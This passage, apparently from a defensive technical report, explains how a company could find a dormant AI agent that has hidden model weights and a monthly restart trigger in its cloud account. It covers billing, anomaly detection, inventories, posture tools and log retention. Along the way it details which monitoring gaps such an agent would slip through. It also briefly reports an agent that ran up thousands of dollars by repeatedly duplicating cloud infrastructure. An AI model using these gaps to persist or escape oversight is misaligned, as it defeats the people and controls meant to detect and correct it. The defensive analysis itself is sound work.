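Google Cloud's documentation suggests that free usage appears in billing data. Google Cloud implements its free allowances as credits, so the usage has a row with its normal cost, and a credit of the type "FREE_TIER" cancels the charge. If free usage did not appear, the billing data would show neither the function nor an agent that relies on a hosted model and stores no weights.

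The evidence for AWS is slightly less direct. AWS's *Using the Free Tier API* describes a tool that reports usage within free allowances by service, region, operation and amount. In its sample response, a customer has used 287 of a million free requests to Glue, a data-processing service. AWS therefore meters free usage, although the sample doesn't name individual resources. *I checked the free tier for t4g.small* (2026), from the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, shows a row from a detailed report. A Classmethod engineer ran a small server under a free trial, and the row for 4 January 2026 lists the server's ID, its region, 24 hours of usage and a cost of $0.0.

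Neither example involves a Lambda function, but the detailed report probably includes free Lambda usage too. Lambda's allowance, like Glue's, is what AWS calls "always free", meaning it never expires, and the report includes even a free server. Administrators can check this in their own account by running a test function once and looking for it in the report a day or two later.

A row with no cost is easy to miss. Most people sort the report by cost, which puts the agent's function at the bottom, and a filter for charges above zero removes it. Filtering by usage works better. AWS's free-tier alerts don't help, because AWS sends them when a customer passes 85% of an allowance, and one run a month uses a millionth of the free requests. Customers can set a budget that alerts them to any spending. This suits an account that should cost nothing, such as an old test account, but in an account with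 normal spending the alert would go off every month.

Even heavy usage can go unnoticed if nobody has to pay for it. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers stole a key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 of model credits. A model developer had given METR the credits for free, and weeks passed before anyone noticed. A company that receives credits should therefore review its total usage, not just the amount left after credits are subtracted.

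### Why anomaly detection misses a constant charge

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is a free service that looks for unusual spending. According to Classmethod's *What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at*, a machine-learning model first compares current costs with past patterns to detect anomalies, and the service then sends an alert if an anomaly exceeds a threshold. AWS says the model accounts for weekly and monthly cycles and natural growth, and that the check runs about three times a day. Each alert includes likely causes, broken down by service, account, region and usage type.

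Suppose the company normally spends $100 a day on storage. On day 0 the agent raises this to about $100.77, a change of less than 1% and well within the ordinary variation of most accounts. Within a few weeks the extra 77 cents is part of the pattern the model has learned, and the difference between expected and actual spending returns to zero, where it stays for the next 13 months. The model is working as intended, since TechTarget's *AWS Cost Management adds anomaly detection* gave a large one-time jump and a persistent rise over time as examples of what AWS built the service to catch.

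A company that had never used AWS storage would not get an alert either. Anomaly detection for a new service requires 10 days of history, and by then the model's only baseline would be 77 cents a day.

Lowering the alert threshold would not solve this. The customer in Speed's report had asked for alerts when an anomaly was at least $100 and at least 40% above normal. Reducing those figures enough to catch 77 cents would produce alerts for every small change in the company's work, but still none for the 77 cents after the first few weeks.

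The service is more useful at the restart. At Air and colleagues' hourly estimate, the two GPUs for the 122-billion-parameter model would cost $120 to $192 a day, and a larger model would need more GPUs. This spending should stand out in an account that regularly rents a few machines. If the account has never rented any, the 10-day rule applies again, and the agent could spend $1,200 to $1,920 before the service had enough history to detect it. A budget with a fixed limit needs no history, so companies should set one for services they do not expect to use.

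Speed's customer used Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, and owed $30,141.33 for it in April 2026, but received no warning before the invoice. AWS billed Claude through its marketplace for other companies' products, which the anomaly service did not cover at the time. Credits had paid for the first $8,026.54, and AWS sent no notice when they ran out. In August, AWS (2026) extended the service to other companies' models on Bedrock, with no setup required. Calls that an agent makes to a model outside AWS with its own key still add nothing to the AWS bill.

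### Searching for charges that stay the same

To find a dormant agent, an administrator has to examine charges that have not changed for a long time, which is roughly the opposite of anomaly detection.

A good first step is to look for services and regions that the company did not use before. The administrator can compare every combination of service and region in the latest report with those from a year or two earlier. The bill is much more convenient for this than CloudTrail's event history, because a detailed report can cover all of an organization's accounts and regions in one set of files. The comparison would quickly reveal a terabyte of data in a region where the company has nothing else, but not a terabyte stored next to the company's other data.

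Next, the administrator can look for storage buckets that the company pays for but never reads. These have storage charges every day and no charges for reading or retrieval. Backups and old archives also fit this pattern, and in most companies they will make up most of the results. Request rows may not name the bucket, so it helps to check first how they appear in the company's own report. Opening a bucket in the AWS console also generates charges for listing and reading, so the only requests on a bucket's record may come from an administrator who browsed it.

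Changes in the amount of data stored can narrow the search further. Buckets in active use grow and shrink, and backups usually grow or rotate. Model weights do not change, so the agent's bucket would reach its full size within hours or days of first appearing and then stay exactly that size. Plenty of harmless data follows the same pattern, such as the files of a finished project, but the list of matching buckets should be short enough to check by hand.

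Administrators can also look for charges without an owner. Cloud customers can attach tags (mostly labels, in Google Cloud billing) to their resources, such as a team name, and include them in the detailed export. An untagged bucket stands out only if the company normally tags everything. A tag is only text typed in by whoever created the resource, so for old resources somebody should ask the named team whether the resource is really theirs.

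To find the version of the agent that calls a hosted model, the administrator can use only the function's rows. They can search for functions that run rarely and at regular intervals, with usage above zero and a cost at or near zero. Many companies have dozens of such functions, because monthly reports and clean-up jobs fit the same description.

### Two cases of active spending

Two incidents in 2026 show how different an active agent, or an intruder using a model, looks on a bill. In the first, the three-person agency from the InfoQ article was charged $14,000 for a single day, about as much as it would normally spend in a century. The team had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock that was supposed to use Haiku, a small Claude model, and cost less than $100. Attackers stole long-term access keys from one of the agency's machines and used them to call Claude models. The keys gave full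 access to Bedrock, and AWS had removed the setting for enabling individual models the year before, so every model was available.

The second case involved an agent that was following instructions. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), written by a network engineer, describes how an agent asked to join DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering. The agent's operator wanted an index of the network and had given the agent full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ, the agent decided it needed five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and functions. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the charge to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server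 rented for $5 a month could have done the job.

The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour, while the running example in standard storage costs about 3 cents an hour. Even at $272 an hour, the billing data arrived too late to be useful. InfoQ reports that Cost Explorer data can be up to 24 hours old and that AWS's budget tool relies on the same data, so an automatic response to overspending begins after the money has been spent. CloudTrail takes only minutes to record a request to rent a machine or call a Bedrock model.

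This delay hardly matters when looking for a dormant agent, because a charge that has recurred daily for 14 months is no harder to find without the latest day. It matters a great deal when an agent restarts, so a company that wants to stop a restart should rely on alerts from the audit log. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the $14,000 case, recommends alerts on requests for large machines, with budgets and anomaly detection as a backup. He also recommends that organizations with several accounts block expensive machine types in the accounts that agents use. If a company blocked GPU machines wherever it doesn't need them, an agent like the one in the running example could not run its model there, even if nobody had noticed it.

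The two cases also left different evidence. The DN42 agent created machines, which an administrator could have seen in the account while they were running. The attackers in the Bedrock case only made requests, so the evidence consisted of log entries, the charges and the stolen key.

### When nobody pays

Someone has to pay for a dormant agent's storage, and each payment leaves a record with a bank or card company. In the running example, the company pays without knowing it, and the agent lasts as long as the company keeps the account open. An agent with its own account is in a weaker position because it, or a person acting for it, needs a payment method that works every month for 14 months. The total is small, from $13.86 to $322, but each card payment links the account to a cardholder, in addition to whatever the provider learned when it checked the customer's identity.

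If a payment fails, cloud providers typically retry it, send warnings, and then suspend the account. If the debt remains unpaid, they eventually close the account and delete its contents. The timing depends on the provider, the contract and the payment method. While the account is suspended, its functions and schedules may not run, and if the agent's trigger no longer works, the agent is switched off rather than dormant. Paying the debt before the provider deletes the files could make the agent dormant again.

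A dormant agent would have difficulty preventing this, because the warnings go to an email address and no model is running to read them. The monthly function could run a simple check for unpaid bills, but it could do little about an expired card without help from a person or a running model, and running the model would cost far more than the missed storage payment.

An account that stays within its free allowances owes nothing, so it could go for years without a payment that might fail. Credits can also postpone the first payment. This applies mainly to agents that use hosted models, since storing a terabyte of weights costs money from the first month unless credits cover it. An agent that uses a hosted model also depends on the account at the model company that its key belongs to. That account may cost nothing while the agent is dormant, but it must have credit or a working payment method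 when the agent calls the model again. If the key belongs to the company, the first charge from the restart will appear on its bill from the model company.

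## What asset inventories and posture tools show

An asset inventory helps find dormant agents because it lists resources even when they are inactive. The role in the running example costs nothing, so it has no row of its own on the bill, and it may leave no entry in the default logs between day 0 and the restart, but the inventory lists it throughout. However, an inventory doesn't show what a resource is for or whether anyone needs it, and a large company's inventory can have tens of thousands of entries. Administrators can narrow the list using the dates identities last acted, the providers' idle-resource detectors, and posture tools, which scan cloud accounts for risky settings and unused resources.

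### Three inventory services

Customers have to turn on AWS Config, AWS's inventory service. According to AWS, Config then finds every resource of a supported type in the region and records its settings and related resources in a "configuration item". A company that turned Config on in month 13 would find the agent's resources on the list, but no history of earlier changes. Config keeps the list current by sending the same kinds of API requests an administrator would use to look up a resource's settings. It also re-examines resources periodically to catch changes made outside the API.

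Every six hours, Config delivers history files, which contain only the resources that changed in that time. The agent's resources would appear in these files on day 0 and not again until they changed. A configuration snapshot, which the customer has to request, contains every resource that Config records, so snapshots are the better source for finding a dormant agent. Administrators with a snapshot from a year ago can compare it with a new one to find the resources whose settings are identical.

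Config supports most of the resource types in the running example, including buckets, functions, roles, EventBridge rules and the secrets in which a customer can store keys. It links a function to its role, and a secret to the function that AWS associates with it. It does not link an EventBridge rule to the function the rule starts, so an administrator has to look up the rule's targets. For EventBridge Scheduler, Config supports groups of schedules but not individual schedules, which administrators should get from Scheduler itself.

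On Google Cloud, an administrator can search a whole organization with Cloud Asset Inventory. It covers resources, the permissions on them and, if the customer has set this up, the software on virtual machines. According to Google Cloud, the service keeps 35 days of change history but still returns the latest status of assets that have not changed in that time, so a dormant agent still appears in the results. A basic query returns little more than each asset's name, its place in the organization and when it last changed. Administrators have to request the full metadata, which for a virtual machine includes the creation time and the service account it runs under.

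Creation times are particularly useful when the log entries from the installation no longer exist. An investigator who finds one suspicious function can search for everything else created within the same hour. In the running example, that search should find the bucket and the identity.

Cloud Asset Inventory has two limitations, neither serious for finding dormant agents. Google Cloud warns that the inventory can occasionally miss an update, but almost all updates appear within minutes and the current data should eventually be correct. The inventory provides data on the relationships between assets only to customers of certain other products, such as the paid tiers of Security Command Center. Without those products, administrators have to work out for themselves which function uses which identity.

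Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Resource Graph, a free service. Azure's control plane notifies Resource Graph when a resource changes, and Resource Graph also scans all resources regularly in case it missed a notification. Administrators can search by any resource property and see the last 14 days of changes. But Microsoft notes that results cover only the subscriptions (roughly, accounts) that the person searching has permission to read, and some queries don't indicate that the results are partial. An administrator without access to the agent's subscription could search for scheduled functions and get a plausible list without learning that the subscription was missing. Comparing the subscriptions in the results with those on the company's bill can reveal the gap.

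### When an identity or function last acted

AWS also records when access keys, roles and permissions were last used. Customers do not have to turn this on, and it covers some activity that the default logs leave out.

AWS's *New in IAM* (2015) announced that customers could see when an access key was last used, in which region and with which service. The record goes back to 22 April 2015. According to AWS's *AccessKeyLastUsed*, the region reads "N/A" if nobody has used the key since then. A key created 14 months ago and never used is worth asking about, because a dormant agent might keep a spare key. Sometimes a key shows a recent use that doesn't appear in CloudTrail's event history. AWS attributes such cases to storage data events, which the event history doesn't include.

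According to AWS (2023), a role's last-used date changes when something uses the role's credentials to make a request to AWS. Whether the agent's role looks active therefore depends on what the function checks each month. If it requests a list of the machines in the account, the date is never more than about a month old, so a rule that flags roles unused for 90 days will not flag this one. If it only loads a page on an outside website, the role may look unused even though the function has run every month.

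According to AWS's *RoleLastUsed*, AWS reports a role's activity only for the last 400 days. If the installer tested the role once on day 0 and nothing used it afterwards, the date of that test would disappear after day 400, about 25 days before the restart. The role would then look the same as one that had never been used.

A more detailed report shows when an identity last tried to use each service that its policies allow. AWS keeps this information for at least 400 days in most regions and adds recent activity within four hours. The report includes attempts that AWS refused, so an entry does not prove that the identity gained access. For many services it also shows individual actions, but only management actions such as creating or deleting a resource. If the agent's role read a file in the bucket, the report would show use of the storage service but not the read itself. The report also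 leaves out access granted by a resource's own policy, so administrators should check the bucket's policy separately.

These records do not cover functions. The closest substitutes are a function's rows in the detailed bill and Lambda's monitoring charts, which count runs. The date a role was last used is a poor substitute because several functions can share one role.

### Detectors of idle resources

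Cloud providers have their own tools for finding waste. Google Cloud has detectors for idle virtual machines, unused disks, unused reservations of computing capacity and excess permissions. A dormant agent like the one in the running example has no machine, disk or reservation, so only the detector for excess permissions is likely to flag it.

Google Cloud also looks for whole projects that customers have abandoned. A project is a container for resources, and a company may have thousands of them. Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* lists the signals it uses, which include:

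- API calls and the service accounts that have been active
- network traffic in and out
- virtual machines and database jobs
- the number of stored files, their total size and the requests to read or change them
- whether the project's owners are still active

By default the recommender covers the last 30 days, and customers can extend this to a maximum of a year. In an organization with more than 50 projects, it ranks them by activity and classifies roughly the bottom 10% as unattended, so a company with 1,000 projects would have about 100 classified this way even if it needed them all. The recommender suggests deleting a project if usage is low and nobody has used an OAuth token (a common kind of login credential) there in the last 180 days.

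For smaller organizations, Google uses a fixed test and recommends deleting a project only if it averages fewer than 100 API calls a day, uses no service except logging, and has zero for every other measure. If the agent had a project to itself, its terabyte of weights would put the storage measure far above zero, so Google would not recommend deleting the project. Google provides the measurements for nearly every project, so administrators who read them could easily find a project with a terabyte of files and almost no storage requests.

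These checks don't help if the agent shares a project with working systems, because their activity makes the whole project look active. The company in the running example has only one account, so the equivalent account-level test would find nothing.

The only published results come from Google's announcement, *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021). It reports that the sporting goods retailer Decathlon deleted 775 projects after testing the tool and nobody complained, and that the utilities company Veolia tested it on more than 3,000 projects. These customer testimonials don't include how many recommendations were wrong or how many abandoned projects the tool missed. The lack of complaints suggests that few of the 775 projects were in use, but somebody who needs a project once a year might not have noticed yet.

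Melnyk and Inamov, both product managers at Google, also point out that some projects have little activity by design, such as a "shell" project that only holds an authentication token. A dormant agent that uses a hosted model could look much the same.

### How a posture tool scans an account

A posture tool usually begins by reading the account through the provider's API. The customer gives it a role with permission to read settings, and the tool lists the resources in each service and region. Some tools rely partly on an inventory service. For example, AWS's own posture tool, Security Hub CSPM, has checks that run when a setting changes. According to AWS, some of these produce findings only if the customer records the relevant resource types in AWS Config. A customer who has limited Config to a few types to save money may therefore have checks that appear to be on but never find anything.

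Many commercial tools then copy a virtual machine's disk, open the copy elsewhere, and search it for outdated software, malware and stored passwords or keys. This scan requires no extra software on the machine and does not slow it down. If a dormant agent's files were on the disk of a switched-off virtual machine, the scan could find its keys and perhaps its code. The running example has no virtual machines, so there is no disk to copy.

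Next, the tool links resources, identities and permissions in a graph. In the running example, the schedule starts the function, the function acts through the role, and the role can read the bucket and rent GPU machines. Each item looks ordinary in a list of its own type, but in the graph an administrator can see a scheduled job that can read a single bucket and rent expensive machines, which is an unusual combination for a few kilobytes of code.

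Finally, the tool applies rules to what it has collected. Typical rules flag publicly readable storage, old access keys, unused permissions, unattached disks and resources with no named owner. The tool ranks its findings, usually by how much damage an attacker could do. A private bucket and a function that nobody outside the account can start will probably rank low, so a busy security team may never get to them.

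### Tests for an orphaned resource

An orphaned resource still exists although no known owner or working system needs it. No tool can observe need directly. Tools test for signs of it instead, and there are three main ones:

- **Ownership:** does the resource have an owner who still works for the company?
- **Use:** has anyone used it within some period, such as 90 days?
- **Connection:** does another resource depend on it?

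The simplest way to check whether a resource has an owner is to look for a tag naming a person or team. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an organization that used no standard owner or team tags, so a rule that flags resources without those tags would have flagged everything it had.

Their alternative was to have AI agents search for owners in audit logs, work tickets, code history and staff directories. A tag on a resource might lead to a code repository, then to the people who changed the code, and finally to a current employee. Service accounts and people who have left never count as owners. If an automated process created the resource, the agents look for the person who requested the change.

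The researchers tested this on 100 AWS resources of 50 types. Their system found 92.1% of the known owners, weighted by the strength of their ties to the resource, compared with 54.8% for a general-purpose AI agent with no prior knowledge of the organization. Weighted precision, the share of proposed owners who were correct, was 86.6% for their system and 77.4% for the agent. These results are promising, but the researchers work for a security company and tested their own design in one organization. The known owners also included only those that at least one of the two systems had found, so the true share found is probably lower.

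A resource is much more likely to be an orphan if such a search finds nobody than if it only lacks a tag. But the search can name the wrong owner if an intruder or an agent used an employee's stolen key. Gilat and colleagues treat a record of who created a resource as one of the strongest signs of who owns it. If somebody had installed the agent with Mary Major's key, the search would probably name her as its owner, and the agent's resources would not be flagged as orphans. As with tags, the company should ask the named owner to confirm the result.

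Connection tests have a similar weakness. Every part of the agent is linked to another part, so each appears to have a purpose. A better test checks whether anything outside the group of linked parts depends on any of them. In the running example, nothing does. Plenty of harmless scheduled jobs would also fail, but the result is a list of small, isolated groups that an administrator can review one at a time.

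Google Cloud uses "orphaned" more narrowly, for a project without an owner. It marks such projects for deletion immediately unless they meet one of several conditions, such as recent API activity or a link to a billing account. A project that belongs to an organization is never orphaned in this sense, because the organization counts as its owner. Few companies could rely on this rule to remove a dormant agent, since their projects normally belong to an organization and anything that stores a terabyte needs a billing account.

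Orphaned resources also differ from dangling ones, which the customer has given up but something still refers to, such as a deleted bucket that a web address still points to. Somebody else can then create a bucket with the same name and receive the address's visitors. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) followed cloud-hosted resources for three years and found that attackers do this to well-known organizations, preferring cheap resources whose names they can choose. An administrator who deletes an orphaned bucket should therefore remove any references to it first.

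### The running example in these tools

The table shows how the agent would appear to a company that uses AWS Config and a typical posture tool. The exact rules vary between tools.

| Part of the agent | Does Config list it? | What might flag it | Why it might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | Yes, with its settings but not its files | No owner tag, or no requests for months | It is private and looks like an archive |
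| Function | Yes, with a link to its role | No owner tag, or an outdated version of its programming language | It has a trigger and runs every month |
| Schedule | Yes, if it is an EventBridge rule | Probably nothing | It is active and starts a function that exists |
| Role | Yes, with its permissions | An unused permission to rent machines | A function uses it |
| Key for a hosted model, if there is one | Yes, if it is in AWS's Secrets Manager | Nobody has changed it for over a year | The function needs it |
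| GPU machine | No, because it does not exist yet | Nothing until the restart | Not applicable |

The role's unused permission is the most promising of these. The role has been able to rent machines for 14 months but has never done so. AWS has tracked management actions for its machine-rental service since April 2021, and it also has an analyzer that continuously monitors accounts for unused access. If the company removed the permission because of a finding, the agent could not use that role to rent a GPU machine. Many ordinary roles also have unused permissions, so the finding alone is weak evidence of an agent.

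The version that calls a hosted model is harder to detect because it needs no permission to rent machines and has no bucket. If its owner tags are in order, a tool may flag nothing except the age of its key. If the key is in the function's settings rather than in Secrets Manager, some posture tools can recognize it as a misplaced secret. Companies usually treat such findings as careless programming, and the obvious fix is to move the key somewhere safer. Whoever moves it should also ask why the function needs access to a model.

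### Missing accounts, resource types and file contents

A posture tool scans only the accounts that the customer has connected to it. Employees sometimes open an account for a test with a company credit card, and that account may never appear in the central tool. The company should look for such accounts by comparing the accounts in its tools with those in its cloud organization, on its bills and in employees' expense claims. AWS Config works region by region, so a company that turns it on only in its usual regions will miss resources in the others. It should turn Config on in every region and combine the results with an AWS aggregator. AWS now also offers connectors between Config and other providers' clouds for customers who use several.

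Inventories also lag behind new services. On 2 September, AWS (2026) added 60 resource types to Config, including several from Bedrock AgentCore. One is the "token vault", part of AgentCore's system for handling agents' credentials. Config already covered other parts of AgentCore, such as the runtime and memory, so for a time customers could see an agent's memory in the inventory but not the vault. Customers who record all resource types get new ones automatically, while those who selected individual types should review their selection.

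For resource types that Config does not support, administrators can query the service directly or use AWS's mapping tool, Workload Discovery, which does this for them. According to AWS's *Supported resources*, the tool covers Bedrock agents and models that customers have imported into Bedrock.

The largest gap in asset inventories is the contents of files. Config records a bucket's access policy, tags and deletion rules, so an empty bucket and one with a terabyte of weights can look identical in the inventory. Some security products scan stored files, but mostly for personal data, card numbers and passwords, which model weights don't contain in readable form. An administrator can learn more from a list of the files' names and sizes. Weights are usually in a few very large files, often with an extension such as ".safetensors" that few other programs use. Anyone can rename a file, so large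 files with uninformative names are also worth checking.

For an agent without weights, somebody has to read the function's code, but a script can narrow down which functions to read. It can download the code of every function in an account and search it for the web addresses of model companies and for commands that rent machines. Functions that match and also run on a schedule should be few enough for a person to read.

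## How long each record is kept

The agent in the running example restarts around day 425. By then, the log entries from its installation have expired on all three large clouds unless the customer arranged to keep them longer. AWS and Azure keep management events for 90 days by default, and Google Cloud keeps its equivalent for 400. The inventory still lists the function, schedule and role, and the bill still includes a charge for storing the weights.

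### Retention periods at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

Each cell of the table lists the default period, then, after the slash, the longest period a customer can arrange. "Until deleted" means the customer can export or copy the records to its own storage, where they stay until somebody deletes them.

| Record | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management events | 90 days / until deleted | 400 days / until deleted | 90 days / until deleted |
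| Data events | Not recorded / until deleted | Mostly not recorded, 30 days once turned on / until deleted | Not collected / until deleted |
| Sign-ins | 90 days / until deleted | 400 days / until deleted | 7 or 30 days, by licence / until deleted |
| Detailed billing | No export / until deleted | No export / until deleted | No export / until deleted |
| Inventory history | Off, 7 years once turned on / until deleted | 35 days / until deleted | 14 days / until deleted |
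| Last-used data | 400 days for roles, no expiry for access keys | 30 days of project activity / 1 year | No close equivalent, so sign-in logs have to serve |

The AWS figure for management events applies to CloudTrail's free event history, which also includes console sign-ins. When AWS starts recording a new kind of event, it does not add past events of that kind to the history. AWS warns that a full 90-day record of the new kind therefore takes 90 days to build up.

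Google Cloud has two built-in log stores. Its *Logging quotas and usage limits* lists a retention period of 400 days for `_Required`, which holds Admin Activity logs, and 30 days for `_Default`, which holds Data Access logs if the customer has enabled them. Customers cannot change the 400-day period. According to Google Cloud's *Store log entries*, `_Required` also holds login audit logs, and customers cannot delete it or choose what goes into it. In a project, customers can set the retention period for `_Default` to between 1 and 3,650 days. For a folder or organization it stays at 30 days, and customers who want longer have to route the entries to a log store in a project.

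Azure's activity log is closer to CloudTrail's history. Microsoft's *Send Azure Monitor activity log data* states that Azure keeps entries for 90 days and that nobody can change or delete them.

Azure sign-in records are in Entra ID and expire much sooner. Microsoft keeps Entra's sign-in and audit logs for 7 days on the free edition and 30 days on the two main paid editions, P1 and P2. On the free edition, collection does not begin until somebody opens Entra ID or uses its reporting interface. Upgrading does not bring back expired data, so a company that buys a licence after an incident starts with at most a week of history.

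AWS Config keeps records for seven years by default, by far the longest of the fixed default periods, but it has no records from before the customer turned it on. Google Cloud keeps its history of changes for 35 days and Azure for 14, but these limits don't apply to their lists of current resources.

### Entries that expire and records that renew

If the provider keeps an entry for *R* days, a search on day *D* can find an entry from day 0 only if *D* is no greater than *R*. The installer creates the function only once, so no new creation entry will appear after the first one expires.

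The inventory records the account's current state, so it lists the function for as long as the function exists. Rows in detailed billing may eventually expire, but the bucket produces a new one every day, so it keeps appearing there. A role also remains in the inventory, but the date of its last use drops out after 400 days.

A company that relies on the default logs can still catch every creation entry if it searches often enough. On AWS and Azure, that means listing new functions, schedules and roles at least every 90 days. A review every two months is safer than a quarterly one, because most quarters last longer than 90 days and entries from the first day or two may already be gone. On Google Cloud, an annual review would do. Sign-ins on the free edition of Entra would need a weekly review, which few companies will keep up by hand.

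### The agent after 30, 120 and 425 days

The next table applies the default retention periods to an agent found after 30, 120 or 425 days of inactivity, if the customer exported nothing and turned on no optional logging.

| Question | 30 days | 120 days | 425 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the function exist? | Yes, on all three | Yes, on all three | Yes, on all three |
| Who created it? | Answerable on all three | Google Cloud only | Unanswerable |
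| From which address? | Answerable on all three | Google Cloud only | Unanswerable |
| When? | Answerable to the second on all three | To the second on Google Cloud, otherwise from creation dates | From creation dates only |
| How did the installer sign in? | AWS and Google Cloud, and just about to expire on Azure with a paid licence | Google Cloud only | Unanswerable |

After 30 days, nearly all the records are still available to the investigator. The main exception is at a company on the free edition of Entra, where the record of the installer's sign-in expired more than three weeks ago. Azure's activity log would still show which identity created the function and the address it used.

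After 120 days, the creation entries on AWS and Azure have been gone for a month, while those on Google Cloud remain for another 280 days. But the address in a Google Cloud entry may be of little use. According to Google Cloud, the log replaces it with "private" when one Google service calls another over the internal network, and with "gce-internal-ip" for some virtual machines that have no external address. If the installer worked from a machine inside Google Cloud, the log may not show where the installation came from, even on day 1.

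By day 425, the Google Cloud entries have been gone for 25 days and the AWS and Azure entries for 335. Of the three questions, only "when" can be partly answered, because many resources have their own creation date. An AWS role has one, but a Lambda function has only the date it was last modified. A company that set up a billing export before day 0 can also find the day the bucket's first row appeared.

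No comparable record shows who created the function or from where. An investigator who knows which key created it can revoke that key and list everything else its holder did. Without that information, the company has to consider replacing every credential that could have created the function 14 months ago, including some whose owners have left. It also has to search every region for other resources created that week, because it cannot search by user.

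On day 425, the default logs may still hold some evidence about the agent, but not about the installer. If the monthly check includes a request that CloudTrail logs as a management event, such as listing the account's machines, the event history will contain about three of the 14 checks. Those entries show that something is using the function's role on a regular schedule, but the oldest one does not mark the start of the activity.

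### Exporting logs and protecting the copies

Customers who need to keep log entries longer usually copy them to storage they control before the entries expire. To do this, they create a trail on AWS, a "sink" (a rule that routes entries to a destination) on Google Cloud, or a "diagnostic setting" on Azure.

Storing management events is cheap. AWS delivers one copy to a bucket without a CloudTrail charge, so the customer pays only for storage. Suppose the company's management events come to 5 gigabytes a month and it keeps them for 30 months. At the prices AWS listed in late September, the full 150 gigabytes would cost $3.45 a month in standard storage, or about 15 cents a month in Deep Archive. Restoring everything from Deep Archive would cost about $3. However, CloudTrail writes many small files, and AWS bills for extra data on each file in Deep Archive, so a company should combine the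 files before moving them there.

If the company also logged data events, such as every file read and function run, and the entries came to a terabyte a month, storing 30 months of them would cost $690 a month in standard storage or $29.70 in Deep Archive. These figures exclude AWS's charge for recording each event.

Azure customers can send the activity log to Log Analytics, Microsoft's log search service, which can keep it for up to 12 years, or to plain storage, which has no limit. The University of Illinois' *What is logged in Azure and how long are the logs retained?* notes that storage is less expensive. Log Analytics is easier to search.

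Several details can leave a company with less history than it thinks it has:

- The default retention period in Log Analytics is also 90 days, so a company that exports the activity log there and leaves the setting alone gains better searching but no extra time.
- On Google Cloud, Admin Activity logs routed to another project bypass that project's built-in stores, so the customer needs a sink in the destination project as well, or the copies are not stored.
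- A longer retention period may not apply to entries already in storage. The University of Illinois describes an older Azure export method that fixed each entry's expiry date when it was stored, so that raising the limit from 180 days to 365 did nothing for existing entries.
- Microsoft set 15 September 2026 as the retirement date for "log profiles", its old way of exporting the activity log. A company that set up an export years ago and has not looked at it since should check that it still works.

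Exports normally include only entries logged after the customer sets them up. Google Cloud also lets customers copy existing entries to a storage bucket, so somebody who finds a suspicious project 390 days after its installation has ten days left to save the record of that installation. An AWS customer at the same point can download only the last 90 days of event history, which would not include the installation.

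An exported copy lasts longer than the provider's own log but is easier to destroy. Nobody can delete entries from CloudTrail's event history or Google's `_Required` store, whereas anyone with enough permission in the customer's account can delete a copy from its bucket. The company should therefore keep the copies in a separate account that few people can access, with a write-once setting that blocks deletion until a fixed date. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) lists further protections for US agencies, including regular checks that log files still match their cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if a file does), a record of who has viewed the logs, and an immediate alert to the responsible staff whenever logging stops unexpectedly.

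A small program can also watch for creation events and tag each new resource with the identity that created it. The tag stays in the inventory as long as the resource exists, even after the log record expires. Because people can edit tags, this works best as an addition to an exported log.

### The closure of CloudTrail Lake

CloudTrail Lake combines long retention with easy searching, but AWS closed it to new customers on 31 May 2026 and now provides only critical bug fixes and security updates. Trails are unaffected, so a trail with a storage bucket remains the simplest way to keep entries for years.

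Companies that already use Lake should check whether their data stores cover the whole organization or only single accounts. An organization-wide store will continue to cover accounts that the company adds later. If a company has only single-account stores, Lake will record nothing from its new accounts.

AWS recommends CloudWatch as Lake's replacement, at what it calls a comparable price. CloudWatch takes in logs from many more AWS services and, unlike Lake, can send alerts. But customers have to enable collection separately in each region, so they may miss a dormant agent in a region they forgot. CloudWatch also leaves out CloudTrail's network activity and Insights events. Customers can import Lake data from 2023 onward, but must leave older data in Lake or move it to a storage bucket. AWS advises importing one day of data first to check that searches still work and to estimate the cost.

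### Closed accounts

Closing an account removes the agent and most of the evidence about it. Providers delete the contents after a grace period, normally 90 days for an AWS account, 30 days for a Google Cloud project and 30 to 90 days for an Azure subscription. After that, the weights, function, schedule and role are gone, and the agent can no longer restart from that account. The grace periods can change, so a company should confirm them before closing anything.

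Deleting an account also deletes the logs stored in it. This matters most on Google Cloud, where the `_Required` store accepts only entries from its own project. The customer cannot delete that store directly, but it is part of the project and probably does not outlast it. Copies in another account or project survive, as do billing exports stored elsewhere.

A company that finds an agent in an old test account should save the logs, an inventory snapshot and the function's code before closing the account, because the same installer may have left something in another account. If the agent used a hosted model, the company also has to cancel the agent's key with the model provider, since closing the cloud account does not affect it.

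### Legal and official minimums

Most private companies can choose how long to keep cloud logs, though some industries have rules. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies to keep audit logs for 12 months for systems that handle card data, with the latest three months immediately available.

The US government used to ask much more of its own agencies. Young's memorandum, M-21-31, required them to keep records for 12 months in active storage and then 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search. Its list for cloud systems included CloudTrail, AWS Config, Azure's activity logs and billing data, so the same 30 months applied to all three kinds of record that could show a dormant agent. Google Cloud's logs had to stay in active storage for six months, for a total of 24. On day 425 of the running example, an agency that complied could still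 have looked up the installation, although it might have had to retrieve the entries from cold storage first.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 20 of the 23 it examined had missed the August 2023 deadline for the highest level. It warned that the shortfall would limit the government's ability to investigate attacks.

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), issued as memorandum M-26-14, rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May and set a new minimum. Agencies must be able to search logs immediately for six months after creation and retrieve them for a year. If an agent lies dormant for 425 days after installation, an agency that keeps logs only for the new minimum period can delete the installation entries about 60 days before the agent restarts.

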